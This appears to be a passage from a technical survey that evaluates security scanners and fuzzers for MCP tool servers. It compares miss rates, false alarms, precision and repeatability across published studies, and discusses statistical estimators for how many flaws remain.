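Sun and colleagues ran *VIPER-MCP* on 130 servers with known flaws. It triggered a flaw on 120 and missed 10, a miss rate of 7.7%. However, 67 of the servers are in the set because *VIPER-MCP* had already found their flaws. The flaws in the other 63 come from public vulnerability databases.

If *VIPER-MCP* caught all 67 of its own servers again, its 10 misses were all among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. The paper doesn't identify the ten, but Sun and colleagues attribute them to kinds of flaw that *VIPER-MCP* doesn't model, such as database injection and code injection. It could hardly have discovered those itself, which supports the assumption that none of the ten were among its own 67.

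If that explanation is right, *VIPER-MCP* caught all 53 of the database servers whose flaws it models. This is a strong result, but a system with a true miss rate of 5% would also catch all 53 about one time in 15.

The 63 servers were also easier to test than most. The researchers started with 146 candidates from the databases and ended with the 63 in supported languages, all of which they got running. This miss rate therefore excludes the many servers that never start in a test harness. It also counts servers instead of flaws, so a server with five flaws counts as caught once the fuzzer finds one.

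The rate also applies only to the language model used. In the separate experiment with five other models, the best combination triggered flaws on 88 of the same 130 servers, a miss rate of 32%.

### Other sets of known flaws

Publicly disclosed flaws are a natural source of test cases, but different searches produce different sets. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 flaws disclosed up to February 2026 and does not claim to be exhaustive. Sun and colleagues used different dates and rules and collected 63 from 2025 and 2026. In a set of 24, each extra miss raises the miss rate by about four percentage points. Any such set is also biased towards flaws that someone has already managed to find.

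Researchers can avoid that bias by planting the flaws themselves. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 generated servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan caught only four of the servers. They are deliberately malicious, though, so the result doesn't show how often the scanner would miss a careless handler such as `read_note`. Planted injection flaws would give an exact total, but they might be easier or harder for fuzzers to find than natural ones.

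Fuzzing researchers have built shared benchmarks for other software. *ProFuzzBench* (Natella, 2021) cites LAVA-M, a collection of programs with artificial bugs, and Magma, which uses hand-selected vulnerabilities. ProFuzzBench includes servers for ten network protocols and measures the code and protocol states a fuzzer covers over time. It can show that one fuzzer reaches more of a server than another, but it doesn't supply a list of flaws for counting how many each fuzzer misses.

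Another approach is to inspect files that a scanner did not flag. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched source code from 14,353 MCP servers for 31 suspicious patterns, then read 120 unflagged files. Two of them contained a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%.

The 1.7% is the share of unflagged files with a problem, not the share of problems that the scanner missed. The scan covered 248,817 files and raised 4,719 alerts. Kraishan hand-labeled a sample of the alerts and found that 56% were real, which suggests about 2,600 real findings overall. If 1.7% of the remaining roughly 244,000 files contain a problem, the scanner missed about 4,000, more than it found.

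The estimate is very rough because it depends on two files and assumes the 120 are typical. Kraishan's 95% interval for the rate, 0.5% to 5.9%, corresponds to about 1,200 to 14,400 missed files. Both problems were mishandled login tokens, so the check provides little evidence about missed injection flaws. Kraishan explains that the study can't determine the scanner's overall miss rate.

### Benign servers and false alarms

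A scanner that flagged every server would never miss a vulnerable one, so a miss rate means little without a false alarm rate. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues sampled 130 servers from their large collection, matching the vulnerable set in programming languages and range of tool counts. Two security experts audited each server separately and confirmed that it had no exploitable flaw of the relevant kinds. They settled disagreements by re-examining the code together.

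The researchers then ran *VIPER-MCP* and two other scanners on both sets:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Miss rate | Benign servers flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VIPER-MCP* | 120 of 130 | 7.7% | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 63.8% | 56 of 130 | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 35 of 130 | 73.1% | 32 of 130 | 24.6% |

MCPSafetyScanner, which uses AI agents to probe a server, flagged more benign servers than vulnerable ones. Cisco's scanner flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In this test, an alert from either scanner was nearly useless for identifying servers with an injection flaw. Sun and colleagues explain that Cisco's scanner evaluated tools by their descriptions, so it often flagged powerful but safe tools and could not detect unsafe code behind a harmless-sounding description.

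The test favours *VIPER-MCP*, because the researchers defined both groups by the kinds of flaw it looks for. A server classed as benign could still have a different weakness that another scanner was right to flag. The researchers also had to rewrite MCPSafetyScanner's reporting instructions, because it normally produces a written report instead of a yes or no.

*VIPER-MCP*'s false alarm rate is probably above zero. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on their 273 servers, four of its 11 confirmed exploits were in tools meant to run code, which Sun and colleagues' own definition excludes.

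Real collections usually contain a far smaller share of vulnerable servers than this half-and-half test, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose one server in 100 has an injection flaw. Among 10,000 servers, a scanner with the same error rates as Cisco's would flag about 27 of the 100 vulnerable ones and about 2,440 of the 9,900 others, so only about one alert in 90 would be correct.

### How far scanners agree

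Scanners have also proved unreliable in large surveys. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them working well enough to test while running. Existing scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, which is too many for the label to help anyone choose between them. The researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often disagreed with one another.

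Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, varies widely between kinds of flaw. In Kraishan's sample, it was 93% for dependencies with no pinned version but only 17% for command injection (seven of 42 alerts). A short pattern can detect a missing version number, but a tool has to trace an argument through the code to tell whether it reaches a shell.

Reviews by language models also produce many doubtful reports. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second agent removed obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. Trend Micro gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent running a different model, which kept 438, or 19%, for people to review.

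Zha and colleagues compared five analysers on the same 100 servers and tried to confirm every report by running the tools:

| Analyser | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model reading the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep, which matches code against rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
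| Cisco's MCP scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP has the highest precision, but achieves this partly by discarding real flaws. Without its filters, it produced 519 reports and 168 confirmed flaws, 44 more than the full version. To find those 44, a tester would have had to examine 369 more reports. Zha and colleagues give no overall miss rate because they consider it infeasible to list every flaw in real repositories.

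Three of these studies used Cisco's scanner, with very different results. Sun and colleagues' set-up flagged 67 of 260 servers, and Ananto and colleagues' flagged 46 of 273. Zha and colleagues used a mode that checks whether a tool's code matches its description, and got just two reports from 100 servers. A scanner's name alone therefore doesn't identify what a study tested.

Padilla has not published precision or miss rates for Corvus's test modules, and says that work to measure them on a labelled set is ongoing. Padilla checked the 68 advisories alone and by hand, and acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias.

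### ToFu and five other analysers on 273 servers

In Ananto and colleagues' comparison, ToFu found verified bugs on 118 of the 273 servers. At least one of five other analysers flagged 198, including 110 of ToFu's 118. That leaves eight servers that only ToFu flagged and 88 that only the others did. No analyser flagged the remaining 67.

These numbers can't rank the analysers, because a flag means something different for each one:

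| Analyser | What it counts | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Bugs that a person reproduced | 118 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A language model's verdict on each tool's code | 119 | 71 (60%) |
| CodeQL | Matches with a fixed set of security queries | 95 | 56 (59%) |
| ToolFuzz | Errors or wrong answers when an agent uses a tool | 92 | 56 (61%) |
| *VIPER-MCP*, code analysis only | Possible routes from an argument to a sink | 48 | 36 (75%) |
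| Cisco's MCP scanner | Risky words, descriptions or mismatched code | 46 | 23 (50%) |

ToFu's figure is also the only one that people had fully checked. Before manual review, it had flagged 147 servers.

ToFu flagged 43% of all the servers, so about 43% of any other analyser's flags would match ToFu's by chance. *VIPER-MCP*'s 75% is well above that, as expected from a system that also follows tool arguments. The 50% for Cisco's scanner is not much better than chance.

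Two tools can flag the same server without finding the same flaw. On MCP-Facebook, CodeQL raised 28 alerts and ToFu found three bugs. But most of the CodeQL rules that fired on the servers examined look for problems unrelated to tool arguments, such as sensitive values in logs and disabled certificate checks. Cisco's scanner raised 44 alerts on the Sitecore server, where some of its rules match words in tool descriptions that indicate a powerful capability.

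In a few cases, the analysers reported the same flaw. ToFu, CodeQL, ToolFuzz, Claude Sonnet 5 and *VIPER-MCP*'s code analysis all flagged one path traversal in paper-search-mcp.

ToFu did not get past startup or input checks on about 63% of the 88 servers that only the other tools flagged, so 88 is not a count of its misses. The comparison may also understate what source-code analysis can do, because it includes only servers that ran successfully under ToFu, and CodeQL could have examined the other 1,131 repositories.

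### Three identical runs

Repeated runs of the same fuzzer can also find different bugs. As noted earlier, the three full runs in ToFu's ablation experiment found different sets of candidate bugs, although their totals were within about 2% of each other.

Ananto and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items on either list:

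```text
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Pairs of ToFu runs scored between 0.75 and 0.81. If two runs report 430 candidates each, a score of 0.75 means they share about 369 and each reports about 61 that the other lacks. A developer who ran ToFu once and fixed everything it reported could therefore expect a second run to report dozens of existing candidates that the first missed.

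Random choices in the fuzzer generally explain only part of such differences. Servers may also behave differently given the same input, for example because of threads or timing. Natella describes patches that make the ProFuzzBench servers more predictable, such as fixing the seed of a random number generator. Even so, a standard measure of repeatability stayed below 50% for several of the servers.

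*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. It recommended running each fuzzer several times, comparing the results with statistical tests and, where possible, counting known bugs found. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) reviewed 150 later papers and found that many still ignored the advice on statistical tests. It also found that some researchers had obtained CVE numbers for bugs of doubtful importance, which is a reason not to compare tools by CVE counts.

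Ananto and colleagues only partly followed this advice, because they ran the full system three times but each reduced version once. They describe the drop from an average of 430 candidates to 396 with mechanical seeds as about eight standard deviations. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and a t-test that accounts for this gives a probability of about 1 in 40 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The drop is probably real, but it is less certain than a difference of eight standard deviations would normally imply.

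### Code coverage as a stand-in for flaws

When no one knows how many bugs a program has, researchers often compare fuzzers by code coverage. Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman tested this practice in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), using ten fuzzers on 24 programs. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But the rankings by coverage and by bugs found did not agree strongly, so the fuzzer with the most coverage was not always the best at finding bugs.

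Their fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors. Coverage is probably a weaker guide for path traversal, because a malicious file path can trigger exactly the same code as a harmless one.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches find `a` and `b` flaws, with `m` in common, the same reasoning gives:

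```text
estimated total = a × b / m
```

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Zha and colleagues' results show how badly it can fail when these assumptions don't hold. They counted how many confirmed single-tool flaws SCAN-MCP shared with three other analysers, which is enough to make three estimates for the same 100 servers:

| SCAN-MCP (105 flaws) compared with | Flaws found by the other | Shared | Estimated total |
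|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 129 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 272 |
| A language model alone | 58 | 14 | 435 |

The first estimate is too low, because SCAN-MCP and the language model together confirmed 149 flaws. Semgrep and SCAN-MCP probably tend to find the same obvious cases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Analysers that specialise in different flaws overlap less, which raises it. The true total could be close to any of the higher figures or above them all.

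Repeated runs of one fuzzer fit the method better. Ananto and colleagues don't publish how many candidates appeared in exactly one or two of their three runs, but the overlaps allow an approximate calculation. If the average Jaccard score was 0.78, the runs found about 501 different candidates: 342 in all three, 105 in two and 54 in only one. A standard estimator from ecology, developed by Anne Chao, uses the last two numbers to put a lower bound on how many remain unseen:

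```text
unseen ≥ (2/3) × 54² / (2 × 105) ≈ 9
```

So further runs would probably find at least nine more candidates. This low number suggests that repeating the same runs would add little, but the estimate covers only what ToFu can find in 60 seconds per tool with these seeds and checks. Longer runs and a wider set of checks both exposed real bugs that the standard runs had missed. The estimate also excludes flaws behind a login that the tester doesn't have.

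Other estimates work from individual calls. Residual risk is the probability that the next input would expose a flaw after a run that has found none. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), propose using the probability that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound. The Good–Turing formula estimates that probability from how many pieces of code the fuzzer has reached exactly once:

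```text
chance of new code on the next call ≈ pieces reached exactly once / number of calls
```

If a fuzzer made 2,600 calls to `convert_file` and reached three branches exactly once each, the estimate would be 3/2,600, or about 0.12%. The more branches a fuzzer has reached only once, the more new code it is likely to find.

This formula assumes that every call is a random draw from the same unchanging mix of inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates that assumption because it changes its inputs based on the coverage of earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimators then greatly underestimate the risk, and they developed corrected versions.

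A more serious problem for tool servers is that an input can expose a flaw without reaching new code, so the chance of reaching new code is not always an upper bound on the risk. In `read_note`, for example, the estimate would be close to zero after a few hundred calls with harmless file names, even though a single `../private.txt` would expose the path traversal flaw.

The estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs, not an attacker's. When ToFu started without seeds, its next call was unlikely to contain a traversal sequence, but an attacker would try one first.

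Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues apply a related method to code in *Reachable Coverage* (2023). They use estimators like Chao's to predict how much code a fuzzer would reach if it ran indefinitely, which shows how close a run is to its limit. Here too, the limit depends on the set-up. For the version of `read_note` that requires a login token, a run without the token would soon appear complete.

The published evaluations of ToFu, *VIPER-MCP* and Corvus include no estimate of residual risk or reachable coverage. ToFu already records the code each call reaches, so its developers could calculate both for the tools it runs. Corvus receives only replies from remote servers, so it has no code coverage to use in either formula.
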